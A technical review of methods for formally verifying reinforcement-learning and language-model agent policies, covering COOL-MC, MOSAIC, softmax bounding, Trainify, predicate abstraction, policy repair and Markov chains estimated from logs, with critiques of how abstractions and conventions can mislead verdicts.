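The encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the language model f writes an answer, and the parser O reads an action from it. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser returns a default action or stops with an error.

The encoder can omit much of the state. The taxi's full state includes the passenger's location and destination, but the prompt gives only the taxi's coordinates and fuel. It instructs the model to avoid running out of fuel and lists four directions, but doesn't mention picking up passengers. Two states that differ only in whether a passenger is on board therefore produce the same prompt. The trained network in the comparison receives the whole state and learned to carry passengers, so the two agents are checked against the same property but have different tasks.

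Gross and colleagues tested five small open models that could run on a single computer.

| Property | Language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
| Frozen Lake: falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market: goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, one timed out | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, Mistral is the model that never falls into a hole. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions. An agent that never falls in can produce such a chain only by choosing "up" in every cell of the top row. The edge of the grid blocks the intended move and slipping sideways keeps the agent in the row, so it never reaches the goal.

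In the taxi environment, a taxi controlled by a small DeepSeek model never runs out of fuel. The chain the tool built has six states with one transition each, so the taxi passes through all six on every run. The model gave two faulty answers during the build. The verdict therefore depends partly on how the tool handled them, and a different default could have sent the taxi somewhere else.

The stock-market prompt says that any illegal choice, such as trying to sell without owning any stocks, counts as HOLD. COOL-MC's alphabetical rule would instead change that attempt to sell into BUY whenever the trader could afford a stock. If the prompt describes one rule and the tool applies the other, the language model chooses its actions based on a rule that the chain doesn't follow.

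### What a fixed seed does

A language model usually samples its answer word by word. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. That answer is one random draw and may be an unlikely one, so fixing the seed is different from greedy extraction.

Suppose a robot patrols a loop of 20 positions, and at each one a language model gives a safe answer with probability 0.99 and a fatal answer otherwise. If each seed fixes one answer per position, and the draws are independent, 82% of seeds give a safe answer everywhere, and the resulting chain has a failure probability of 0. The other 18% give at least one fatal answer, so the failure probability is 1. But a robot that draws a new answer on every visit eventually fails with probability 1, whichever seed the engineer used for the check. Averaging over many seeds doesn't help much, because the average,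 0.18, is only the probability of failing on the first lap.

A better model would use the probabilities of the possible answers, as Gross and Spieker do for networks that sample their actions. Gross and colleagues could not build one because Ollama, the program that ran their language models, did not provide these probabilities at the time. Estimating them from repeated answers would also have been slow, since one language model needed more than four hours to give answers for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

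These results are from October 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. In work from November 2026, Gross asked two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write the weights of small networks for Frozen Lake, the taxi and the stock market. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability on the first attempt. On Frozen Lake, this meant reaching the goal with probability 0.822, whereas four of the five earlier models fell into the water at least 96% of the time.

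The two studies don't isolate the models' progress, because the task also changed. The newer models received the full PRISM code and wrote a whole policy in advance, while the older ones got a short description and answered one state at a time. Having the language model write network weights also simplifies verification, because the model takes no part in the finished policy and the chain needs no parser or seed. Even at temperature 0, a cloud service may answer the same prompt differently, but this only affects which network it writes, and the verdict on that network is reproducible.

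### A policy that is 98.4% optimal and always fails

An edit meant to repair a taxi network raised its share of optimal choices to 98.4% but made it violate its fuel-reserve requirement. For that edit, Gross had shown the language model up to 200 states in which the network's choice differed from the optimal action Storm had computed. In another round, Gross gave the language model the probability that had failed the requirement and an example run, after which the network met the requirement again.

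The percentage counts every state equally. The environment has at most 6,880 states for this requirement, so at most about 110 choices were still wrong. A single wrong choice is enough to make every run fail if the taxi always passes through the state where it occurs.

Even choosing optimal actions 100% of the time would not have guaranteed success. An action counts as optimal if the taxi can still achieve the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement by acting optimally afterwards. A taxi without a passenger that drives out of the gas station and back in meets this condition at every step, because leaving the station refills its tank. It could do this forever and never complete a job.

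Verifying a simpler substitute, such as a decision tree, in place of the original network can be misleading. A substitute that agrees with the network in 98.4% of all states may still behave completely differently, because the effect depends on which states they disagree in. If they choose the same action in every state that the original policy can reach, their chains are identical. Otherwise, they behave alike until they first reach a state in which they disagree, so the probability of any property differs between them by at most the probability that the original ever reaches such a state. Storm can compute this bound with a single query, and the bound also holds for properties without a deadline.

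The bound can be far too conservative. In the platelet study, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the probability of running out of stock only fell from 0.029 to 0.0287. A policy that often differs from the original can still be a good substitute for a particular property, but finding out requires checking both policies.

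### If the deployed agent runs the same code

None of these conventions makes a verdict wrong if the deployed agent uses them too. This is a good defence for language models, because they need some prompt and some parser to act as agents, and Gross and colleagues say explicitly that their verdict covers the model, prompt and parser together. An engineer who changes the prompt therefore has to check the agent again.

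The defence is weaker for the alphabetical fallback. A bridge authority that receives a request it can't afford will probably reject it or ask for a cheaper plan, rather than choose an action by alphabetical order. A real taxi that tries to drop off a passenger who isn't there wastes some time. The fallback is part of the simulator, and it becomes part of the deployed system only if someone deliberately copies it there.

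COOL-MC can train an agent in one program and check it in a separate PRISM model, and the two need not be formally related. An illegal action might therefore waste a step in the training program but be replaced by a different action in the PRISM model.

A network can also come to depend on the fallback. The prompt for writing weights includes the alphabetical rule, so a language model could safely leave an unavailable action with the largest output wherever the replacement is right. The accuracy score counts that choice as wrong, but it works in the chain. This may partly explain why two networks with only 39% accuracy succeeded every time, although Gross's explanation is that their mistakes were in states that don't affect the property. If the networks do depend on the fallback, the same weights could fail in a system that uses an action mask.

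A modeller can check whether the verdict depends on these conventions by counting the reachable states in which a fallback, a tie-break or a default answer decided the action. If there are none, it doesn't. Otherwise, the modeller can leave the choice open in those states, and in any similar states that then become reachable, and compute the minimum and maximum probability. This range is usually much narrower than the one from keeping every action that a softmax allows, because most states still have only one action. For the delivery robot, the range is 0.70 to 0.95, so a requirement of at least 0.6 holds whichever road the tool substitutes, but whether a requirement of at least 0.8 holds depends on the substitution. If the real robot might ignore an impossible command, the model also needs an action for standing still, which lowers the minimum to 0.

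## Experiments with guaranteed bounds on neural controllers

COOL-MC's state-by-state search can't handle an agent whose state is continuous and can start anywhere in a range. Listing the states would still work for a single start state and a short deadline. Suppose the network picks one action per state, and a fault makes each action execute twice with probability 0.2. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most 128 runs. A program can follow them all and add up the probabilities of those that fail. Bacci and Parker point out that a range of start states would need infinitely many such calculations.

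Their two methods therefore follow whole regions of states at once. The resulting upper bounds are sound, but how tight they are depends on the size and shape of the regions.

### MOSAIC: following boxes of states

Their 2020 method, MOSAIC, uses boxes, which have one interval for each variable. It starts with boxes that cover all the start states and repeats the first three of these steps until the deadline:

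1. It splits each box by action. For each action, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks that action and positive where it doesn't. It then bounds this output over the whole box. If both bounds are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, nowhere. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries again.
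2. It moves each piece forward in time. For every possible fault, interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains all the states the system could reach from that piece.
3. It adds the result to an open-choice MDP and stops exploring any box that touches a failure state.
4. PRISM computes the maximum probability of failure from each start box.

The second step adds states that the system can't reach. Suppose an agent has a position between 0 and 1 and a speed between 1 and 2, and each step moves it forward by its speed. The new box covers positions 1 to 3 and speeds 1 to 2. It includes position 3 at speed 1, but an agent with speed 1 can't get past position 2. Half of the box is unreachable, but a failure state in that half would still make the whole box count as failing.

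If a start box's bound is above the required limit, MOSAIC splits the box and rebuilds the part of the MDP that follows from it. Smaller boxes include fewer unreachable states, which usually lowers the bound.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons and were trained with Q-learning, and both environments had the fault that repeats an action with probability 0.2. The longest deadline was seven steps. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole MDP had up to 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes.

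In part of the pendulum's start region, the bound is 0, which satisfies any limit. Refinement lowered the bounds in many other places and revealed new safe areas, where the verdict changed from inconclusive to satisfied. For cartpole, the bound is close to 0 in large parts of the start region.

A bound of 0 is strong evidence about these networks, because the MDP contains only actions that the network picks. But the bound covers only seven steps, which last 0.14 seconds in standard cartpole (0.02 seconds per step), and a pole that starts near upright can't fall that quickly.

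### Bounding the output of a softmax

In Bacci and Parker's 2022 method, the network samples its actions from a softmax and the environment has no faults. The method's interval MDP needs a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability within a region.

It finds these bounds with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a variable that is either 0 or 1 to record which case applies. The solver can then find the lowest and highest value of each network output over the whole region.

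The softmax itself isn't linear, so the method applies it afterwards. For an action's highest probability, it combines that action's highest output with the lowest outputs of the others. Suppose the first of two actions has outputs between 1 and 2 in some region, and the second has outputs between 0 and 1. The first action's probability then lies between 0.5, from outputs of 1 and 1, and 0.881, from outputs of 2 and 0. (The printed formula uses 1 minus the other action's lowest output, which looks like a misprint. It would give an upper bound of 0.731 here, which is too low if some state really has outputs 2 and 0.)

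These bounds can be loose even though the solver's answers are exact, because the outputs may reach their extremes in different states. For example, if the two outputs rise and fall together and always differ by 1, the true probability is 0.731 everywhere. With only two actions, the softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs, which is linear, so the solver could simply optimise that difference to get the exact range. This applies to two of the three benchmarks in the paper.

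If the range for any action is wider than a chosen limit, the method splits the region. It first samples 1,000 states in the region and runs the network on them. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than the limit, it splits without calling the slower solver. To choose where to cut, it tries each direction in which the region has a face and finds the cut that minimises the cross-entropy

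−(1/m) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here m is the number of samples, pᵢ is the action's probability in the i-th sampled state, and yᵢ is 1 if that state is on one side of the cut and 0 if it is on the other. The value is small when the action is likely on one side and unlikely on the other. Sampling only affects where the cuts go. The solver still computes the bounds for every final piece, so the guarantees hold even if an unlucky sample produces a bad cut.

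The regions are template polyhedra, whose faces must point in directions from a fixed list. Rectangles are the simplest case, and octagons add diagonal faces. In the example with position and speed, diagonal faces can limit position minus speed to between 0 and 1, which removes the unreachable half of the box. Bacci and Parker also tried templates with directions chosen to fit the boundaries between the agent's actions.

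### Twelve bounds for one driving policy

The most informative benchmark is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and at each step a neural network chooses to accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table shows the upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps, and the running time. "Reuse" means that when a new region lies inside an earlier one, the method continues from the earlier one, which makes the model smaller but less precise.

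| Width limit for action probabilities | Rectangles | Octagons | Fitted templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, with reuse | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |
| 0.5, no reuse | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |
| 0.33, with reuse | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| 0.33, no reuse | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

If the requirement allows a collision probability of at most 0.05, the first nine bounds are inconclusive and the last three prove that the policy meets it. With a limit of 0.1, five of the twelve bounds prove that it does.

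Since all twelve bounds are sound, the true probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least twenty times too high. An engineer who stopped after the first half-hour run could have mistaken a fairly safe policy for a very unsafe one. Fitted templates did worst when combined with reuse. Bacci and Parker suspect that these templates group together large areas of the state space, and that these areas eventually overlap with unsafe states.

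Even the best bound covers less than about a second of driving. In the least favourable start state, the car is 3 metres behind the other and 4 m/s faster, so even if it brakes at 1 m/s² the whole time, it closes the gap in about 0.84 seconds. If seven steps lasted longer than that, every policy would crash from this start, and no sound upper bound on the crash probability could be below 1. The policy is therefore "safe" with probability at least 0.969 over seven steps, but certain to crash from this start shortly afterwards. A different network wouldn't help, because the start region includes states from which a collision is unavoidable.

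### A bound of zero for any policy

In the bouncing-ball benchmark, the agent can hit a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the deadline is 20 steps, and the ball starts at a height of 5 to 9 with a speed between −1 and 1. Rectangles with reuse gave an upper bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes. Without reuse the bound fell to 0.006 but took 91 minutes. Octagons gave 0 in 33 minutes with reuse, so the 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction. With a limit of 0.1, either change turns an inconclusive verdict into a satisfied one. (For a narrower range of start speeds, both shapes gave 0 within two minutes.)

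The octagon result is a good demonstration of region shapes, but it probably doesn't depend on the network. A softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so a maximum of exactly 0 means that no sequence of 20 actions can stop the ball. This is plausible for a ball that starts high and loses only 10% of its energy on each bounce. MOSAIC's zeros are different because its networks are deterministic, so the MDP leaves out the actions they don't pick.

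The last benchmark is a pendulum with three actions and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. From a small region around upright, it fails within six steps with probability at most 0.057, and the calculation took about 70 minutes with or without reuse. A limit of 0.1 on the failure probability is therefore satisfied, but the result for a limit of 0.05 is inconclusive. Bacci and Parker could not tighten the bound, because stricter width limits and other shapes exceeded their three-hour timeout.

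Neither paper compares its bounds with simulations or with exact values for individual start states, although such values would take little computation. From one start state, the pendulum has at most 3⁶ = 729 runs. A program could calculate the exact failure probability for thousands of start states, and a single value above 0.05 would prove a violation. If the highest value were 0.056, there would be no point in refining further. Without such a check, the true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.057.

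Building the abstraction takes most of the running time. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning*, Gross and Spieker argue that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their method avoids this problem, but only for discrete states.

### Training the agent on the boxes

*Trainify* (2022), by Jin, Tian and colleagues at East China Normal University, changes the agent instead, so that it fits the abstraction exactly. The method divides the state space into boxes before training, and the network receives only the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state. The agent therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box, and one query per box is enough to extract the policy without error.

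After each round of training, Trainify computes which boxes the agent can reach from each box and checks the required properties on the resulting graph. If a property fails in some box, Trainify splits that box and continues training with the smaller ones. It doesn't test whether the failure is real or caused by the abstraction, so some of the extra training may be unnecessary.

The environment and the policy are both deterministic, and the properties don't involve probabilities. For example, one property is that a car always reaches the top of a hill, and another is that a pendulum never tilts by more than 90 degrees. Jin and colleagues used Trainify to train agents for six control tasks and compared them with conventionally trained agents, which they checked with Verisig 2.0. Across 16 combinations of network and property, they verified all 16 for the Trainify agents and 8 for the conventional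 ones. Of the other eight, Verisig doesn't support the property in six and returned "unknown" in two.

They also simulated every agent, which resolved the two unknown verdicts. Both concern a task called B2, in which the agent must always reach a target region. Verisig couldn't decide because its overestimate of the reachable states only partly overlapped the target. The simulations found 27 violations for one network and 23 for the other, so both agents violate the property. The simulations also found 12 violations by the conventional cartpole agent and none by any Trainify agent.

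Trainify's verification time hardly depends on network size. When Jin and colleagues widened the mountain-car network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, Trainify's time for one property rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds per iteration, while Verisig's rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. Training does slow down with a larger network. On Tora, a task with a cart on a spring, it took 402 seconds per iteration, compared with 217 for the smaller network.

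The Trainify agents earned about as much reward as the conventional agents. Averaged over 100 episodes, they scored higher in four of ten comparisons, the same in four and lower in two. Both lower scores were on B2, where they scored −29 instead of −26 and −27 instead of −24. The conventional agents' higher scores there are less meaningful because those agents sometimes miss the target.

The guarantee still depends on the environment calculation. Trainify finds the edges of each new box by numerical optimisation, and if the optimiser stops at a local extreme, the box is too small. An illustration in the paper gives a range that is too narrow. It applies an acceleration of 0.001 to mountain-car states with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and gives the new velocity range as −0.0035 to 0.0165. By the paper's formula, a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 has a new velocity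 of 0.0189, which is outside that range. The mistake may be confined to the illustration, but a tool that made it could miss a failure.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that sample their actions. Every state in a box has the same action probabilities, so the model can be an ordinary MDP instead of an interval MDP. In the earlier softmax example, the range from 0.5 to 0.881 would shrink to a single number. The model is still somewhat loose, because the states in one box can move into several others. The paper reports tighter upper bounds over longer deadlines than the best previous method, with less computation. If the two methods check differently trained agents, part of the improvement could come from a safer agent rather than a tighter model.

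Like a verdict on a distilled policy, a Trainify verdict applies only to the new agent. It holds only if the deployed version also converts each state into its box before querying the network.

### Grouping states by conditions

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann at Saarland University, introduced a method that keeps the original network and groups states by conditions instead of boxes. The state variables are integers, and a predicate is a condition on them, such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form a block. A solver then checks whether the action the network picks in some state of one block leads to another block.

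At first they had to choose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their method starts with no predicates and looks for a path through the blocks to an unsafe state. If it finds one, it tries to follow the path with real states. This may fail because the environment doesn't allow the path, or because the network picks a different action in the state reached. In the second case, the path existed only because the network picks the path's action in some other state in the same block, so the method adds predicates that separate the two states and starts again.

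The 2023 version ignores probabilities and checks only whether failure is possible. Vinzent and colleagues applied it to 27 networks that stack blocks, solve sliding-tile puzzles or deliver packages. It proved 14 of them safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided after 12 hours. All 7 undecided networks had at least 32 neurons per hidden layer. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found failures in the same 6 networks but proved none of the others safe.

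Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) added probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Unlike Bacci and Parker's methods, theirs has no deadline and produces both a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound is the maximum failure probability in the model made of blocks. For the lower bound, the method collects failing paths and looks for a single start state from which the network really follows them. In an invented example, it finds two failing paths with probabilities 0.15 and 0.10. If both are possible from the same start state, the agent fails from there with probability at least 0.25, which proves that it violates a limit of 0.2. If they need different start states, the lower bound is only 0.15.

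The experiments covered 32 networks, each with two hidden layers, and the limit for each network was 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the block-stacking task, blocks fall onto the table at random, and the agent fails if too many blocks are on it. The accompanying table shows some of the results.

| Task and neurons per hidden layer | Failure probability | Limit of 0.2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | violated | 18 s |
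| 4 blocks, 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | violated | 33 s |
| 4 blocks, 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | satisfied | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks, 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | violated | 4.0 h |
| 4 blocks, 32, with action mask | 0.19 to 1 | inconclusive | out of resources |
| Sliding tiles, 32 | 0.10 to 1 | inconclusive | out of resources |

For 16 of the 32 networks, the method narrowed the range to its target width of 0.05. Ten of those 16 fail with probability of at least 0.95, so most of the method's precise results are for bad policies. For ten of the other networks, including all four that deliver packages, the range was still 0.1 to 1 when time or memory ran out. Action masks made the analysis harder, and it did not finish for 9 of the 13 networks with a mask.

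(In the 2023 experiments, the three block-stacking networks in the first rows' size range were all proved safe with four blocks. The results don't conflict, because the 2026 environment is a modified version in which random drops can cause a failure.)

Refinement, which tightens the bounds gradually, helped verify one of the masked networks. This network stacks four blocks, has 32 neurons per hidden layer and was trained to take the cost of moves into account. Vinzent and colleagues' method ran out of resources when they asked only whether the network met a limit of 0.5. With refinement, the method proved the same limit after 34 minutes. The bounds eventually narrowed to 0.17 and 0.44, so the results for limits of 0.2 and 0.3 remained inconclusive.

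They also translated the networks into the input languages of Storm, PRISM and three other probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the 32 cases. It solved one, in 180 seconds, whereas predicate abstraction took less than 80. These results don't rule out COOL-MC's approach, which keeps the network outside the model checker, but that approach would have to list every state reachable from each possible starting state.

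### Repairing the policy before checking it

If the verdict is still inconclusive after hours of refinement, one option is to repair the policy and check it again. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, presents a loop that does this for policies made of decision trees that imitate neural networks. Trees are easier to repair than neural networks because only one leaf per tree affects the decision in a given state.

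The loop first searches for failing runs by simulation, with random outcomes biased towards failure. It then looks for the decision that caused each failure, meaning a decision made in a state where some policy could still have guaranteed safety, but after which none could. The repair changes the values in the leaves as little as possible while forcing a different action in that state. When the search finds no new faults, a verifier tries to prove the policy safe. Like the 2023 method, the verifier treats a policy as unsafe if any failure is possible, however unlikely.

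Six of the 21 reported policies ended up provably safe. In most of the other cases the verifier ran out of time or memory, although simulation showed a clear improvement. An inverted-pendulum policy, for example, was unsafe from 2.9% of 10,000 test states before the repairs and from none afterwards, but the verifier ran out of memory before it could prove anything.

In only one case, verification found something that simulation had missed. The search found no remaining faults in a truck policy for icy roads, yet the policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of the test states. The verifier found a failing run, the loop repaired the fault behind it, and the verifier then proved the new policy safe. The policy's success rate at reaching the goal fell from 20.4% to 13.8%.

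The repairs usually left the success rate unchanged or raised it, but in block stacking they lowered it. One repaired policy was provably safe but reached its goal in 77.7% of runs, down from 92.0%. Another fell from 91.8% to 37.3% because it began to repeat the same moves, and the verifier still couldn't prove it safe. A policy that repeats the same moves forever can satisfy "never enter an unsafe state", so the requirement also needs to include reaching the goal.

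## Models estimated from recorded runs

Both building an induced chain and bounding regions of states require a model of the environment. For many robots nobody has one. The engineer has a trained policy and a log of what the robot did, and can estimate a Markov chain from the log in four steps:

1. Choose abstract states, such as bands of distance to the nearest obstacle, and assign every recorded moment to one of them.
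2. Count how often the log goes from abstract state i to abstract state j. Call this number n(i, j).
3. Divide by all departures from i, which gives the estimate p(i, j) = n(i, j) / Σₖ n(i, k).
4. Label the states and check the property on the resulting chain.

Estimating a model from recorded runs has one advantage over extraction because the log contains the actions the robot actually took, after any sampling, masking or fallback. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess the action rule.

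The estimates can be wrong in two ways. Frequencies in a finite log differ from the true probabilities by chance, but this sampling error shrinks with more data. Merged states also usually lack the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the current abstract state, and more data does not fix this.

### A million approaches to a wall

In an example with invented numbers, a robot drives up to a wall. On the step after it comes near, it crashes with probability 0.2. Otherwise it turns round, and one step later it is far away again. The probability of crashing within two steps of coming near must be at most 0.18. The true probability is 0.2, so the robot violates this requirement.

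The log uses a single abstract state, "near", both when the robot is approaching and when it has just turned round. In 100 approaches we expect 180 transitions from "near", of which 20 lead to a crash, 80 stay in "near" and 80 lead away. In the estimated chain, the probability of crashing from "near" is therefore 20/180 = 0.111 per step, and the probability of staying there is 80/180 = 0.444. The two-step crash probability is 0.111 + 0.444 × 0.111 = 0.160, so the chain satisfies the requirement.

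| Recorded approaches | Estimated two-step crash probability (95% of logs) | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 to 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.154 to 0.167 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.160 to 0.161 | 0.2 |

The engineer gets the correct verdict about a quarter of the time with 100 approaches, by luck, and almost never with 10,000. Confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities don't help, because they narrow around the wrong number. Splitting "near" into "approaching" and "turned round" would fix the model.

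Without the deadline, the same chain gives exactly the right probability of crashing before getting away, 0.111/(0.111 + 0.444) = 0.2. Counting weights each real state by its recorded visits, and averages with such weights were also exact for the robot's single trip between two rooms. If every run in the log starts in the same abstract state and ends in success or failure, and those end states aren't merged with any others, the chain's probability of failure equals the share of recorded runs that failed. To answer that question, an engineer could skip the chain and count the failed runs. The chain can be wrong if the question involves a deadline or a different starting point, or if the log stops before the runs end.

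Transitions that never occur in the log cause a different problem, because their estimated probability is zero. The softmax robot on patrol at T = 0.1 makes its fatal mistake about once in 485 million steps. A log of a million steps has a 0.998 probability of containing no failure, in which case the estimated chain never fails, although the real robot eventually fails with probability 1. Some estimators avoid zeros by adding a small invented count to every possible transition. If we add one imaginary failure to this log, the chain's probability of eventual failure rises from 0 to 1. Its probability of failure within 1,000 steps rises only from 0 to 0.001, so the choice of estimator matters much less when the property has that deadline.

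### Ten states for a driving robot

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) estimated such a chain for a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal among obstacles. They trained the robot in simulation with a method that produces a deterministic policy, and added random noise to its laser readings.

Their abstract states are levels of risk. In their example, the risk is negligible when the nearest obstacle is more than 3 metres away, and it rises by one level with each metre closer. The experiments use five states, with three levels between "negligible" and "crashed". A separate two-state chain represents whether the mission is still in progress, so the combined chain has only ten states. At each step the mission ends with probability 1/l, where l is the average mission length in the test data.

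They define five properties:

- Safety is the probability that the mission ends without a crash.
- Robustness is the probability of ending without a crash, given that the robot reaches the highest risk level.
- Resilience measures how little the robot strays from negligible risk during a successful mission.
- Detection measures how soon the robot reaches the highest risk level, with a higher score for fewer steps.
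- Recovery measures how quickly it gets from there back to negligible risk. They left this one out of the experiments because neither PRISM nor Storm could compute it.

In the curves Dong and colleagues report, safety and robustness fell as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 2.0, while detection and resilience rose. They suggest resilience may have improved partly because the worst runs now ended in crashes, which the score leaves out. Over 300 episodes of training, resilience and detection became steadier but did not improve.

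To test the method, they increased the number of recorded runs to 500. The four scores were stable, especially from 300 runs onwards, so they used 300 in the later experiments. They did not compute confidence intervals or vary the distance bands. The test therefore covers sampling error but not merging. The estimate for the robot at the wall would also have passed, because it would have settled at 0.160.

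The bands are questionable because they record distance but not speed or direction. Only one of the ten states combines the highest risk level with a mission in progress, so robustness is the probability of finishing safely from that state. That probability is the same whether the robot is heading straight for an obstacle or already backing away.

The rule for ending missions can also change a verdict. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.01 per step and a mission takes exactly 100 steps unless it crashes first. The robot survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. A chain that matches the 100-step average by ending the mission with probability 1/100 at every step gives a survival probability of 0.50, because many missions end early. The model then satisfies a requirement that survival probability be at least 0.4, but the real robot violates it. If the average also includes missions cut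 short by a crash, it drops to about 63 steps and the model's survival probability rises to 0.61.

The definitions of safety and resilience also need care. During training, an episode also ends when the robot has been stuck for more than 1,000 steps. If that counts as ending without a crash, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, which may be part of why safety was high early in training, before the robot had ever reached its goal. Resilience is defined as an expected total up to the successful end of a mission, and under the paper's semantics this total is infinite if there is any chance that the mission never ends successfully. The plotted scores are finite, so the calculation presumably included only successful missions.

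### Learn, verify, repair

Pathak, Metta and colleagues, an Italian group, had been checking learned robot policies in this way for years. Their paper *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement* describes a simulated robot arm that learns to defend a goal in air hockey. States and actions are discrete, and the policy is a softmax over Q-values, with a factor κ in place of 1/T. Their chain is partly extracted and partly estimated, because they computed the action probabilities from the learned values but estimated the effects of the actions from next states observed in simulation.

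Keeping the two apart is useful when the policy is going to change. If the engineer has counted next states separately for each action, new action probabilities can go straight into the formula for the induced chain. A chain like the one for the wheeled robot mixes policy and environment in every count, so any change to the policy requires new runs. (Separate counts are only reliable if the discrete states have the Markov property. Otherwise they still depend on which real states the old policy visited.)

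The policy was going to change because the group wanted to repair it. A model checker, either PRISM or MRMC, computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If that probability is above the limit, COMICS finds a set of paths that accounts for the excess. The repair then adjusts the Q-values along these paths, treating states as worse the closer they are to an unsafe one. The process repeats until the chain meets the limit.

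Lowering κQ by about 4.9 for a low-valued unsafe action repairs a sampling agent by reducing the action's softmax probability from 0.119 to 0.001. The same repair would not change a greedy agent's behaviour. After the repair, the Q-values no longer estimate reward.

Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, argue for keeping the randomness because learning methods designed for safety produce deterministic policies, which are less flexible or effective in practice. They argue that checking and repairing a stochastic policy avoids this problem, under certain restrictions on the state space. *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) applies the approach to iCub, a humanoid robot that reaches for objects close to obstacles. The robot's policy is again learned in a simulator, to avoid damaging the robot. Pathak, Pulina and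 Tacchella (2015), in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, consider a robot whose policy is checked at the factory and then adjusted by its owner at home. They ask whether the robot will still almost never hit a person and, if not, whether the loop can repair the policy. The adjustment also makes the factory's log out of date, so the estimated part of the model may need new data before anyone can trust the repair.

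The clearest numbers come from a study in which the MDP is known and does not have to be estimated. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues put a robot on a square grid. The robot must reach its targets, and its probability of entering a fatal state must be at most 0.001.

| Grid | States | Fatal before repair | Fatal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
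| 48×48 | 2,305 | 0.159 | 0.001 |
| 128×128 | 16,385 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| 256×256 | 65,537 | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| 1,024×1,024 | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The smallest repair took about two seconds and changed 621 of 17,859 transitions. On the largest grid, the result was still well above the limit.

This algorithm changes the chain's transition probabilities directly, one state at a time, shifting probability away from the more dangerous next states. They prove that every step lowers the probability of reaching the target state from at least one state and raises it from none. The proof is about the chain, and a robot can follow the repaired chain only if some policy produces it. In Gross and Spieker's four-position grid, UP is the only action that takes the agent from A to B, and it leads to C four times as often. Any policy that moves the agent from A to B with probability 0.06 must therefore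 move it to C with probability at least 0.24. A repair that lowered the probability of C to 0.1 and left the probability of B unchanged would pass the check, but no policy could produce it. The method allows transitions out of one state to share a variable, which can express this link between B and C. In the robot benchmark every transition has its own variable, which is harmless if each action leads to only one next state.

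### Graphs without violations

Two ways of merging states can give opposite verdicts on the same log. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of merging states for agents in three tasks in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. In Maze and Navigation2, the agent must steer to a goal without hitting anything, and in the third task it chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient.

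Their main method, CAPS, uses a decision tree to group the logged states and labels each group in words, such as "near the start", to make the resulting graph readable. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the logs. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates future safety costs, and a group counts as unsafe if its estimate is above a threshold. Storm then checks whether the agent has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group. For comparison, Le and colleagues built graphs of similar size with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

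| Task | Policy's action preserved: CAPS | Policy's action preserved: k-means | Violations found: CAPS | Violations found: k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% of groups | 60% | 5 to 11 | 2 |
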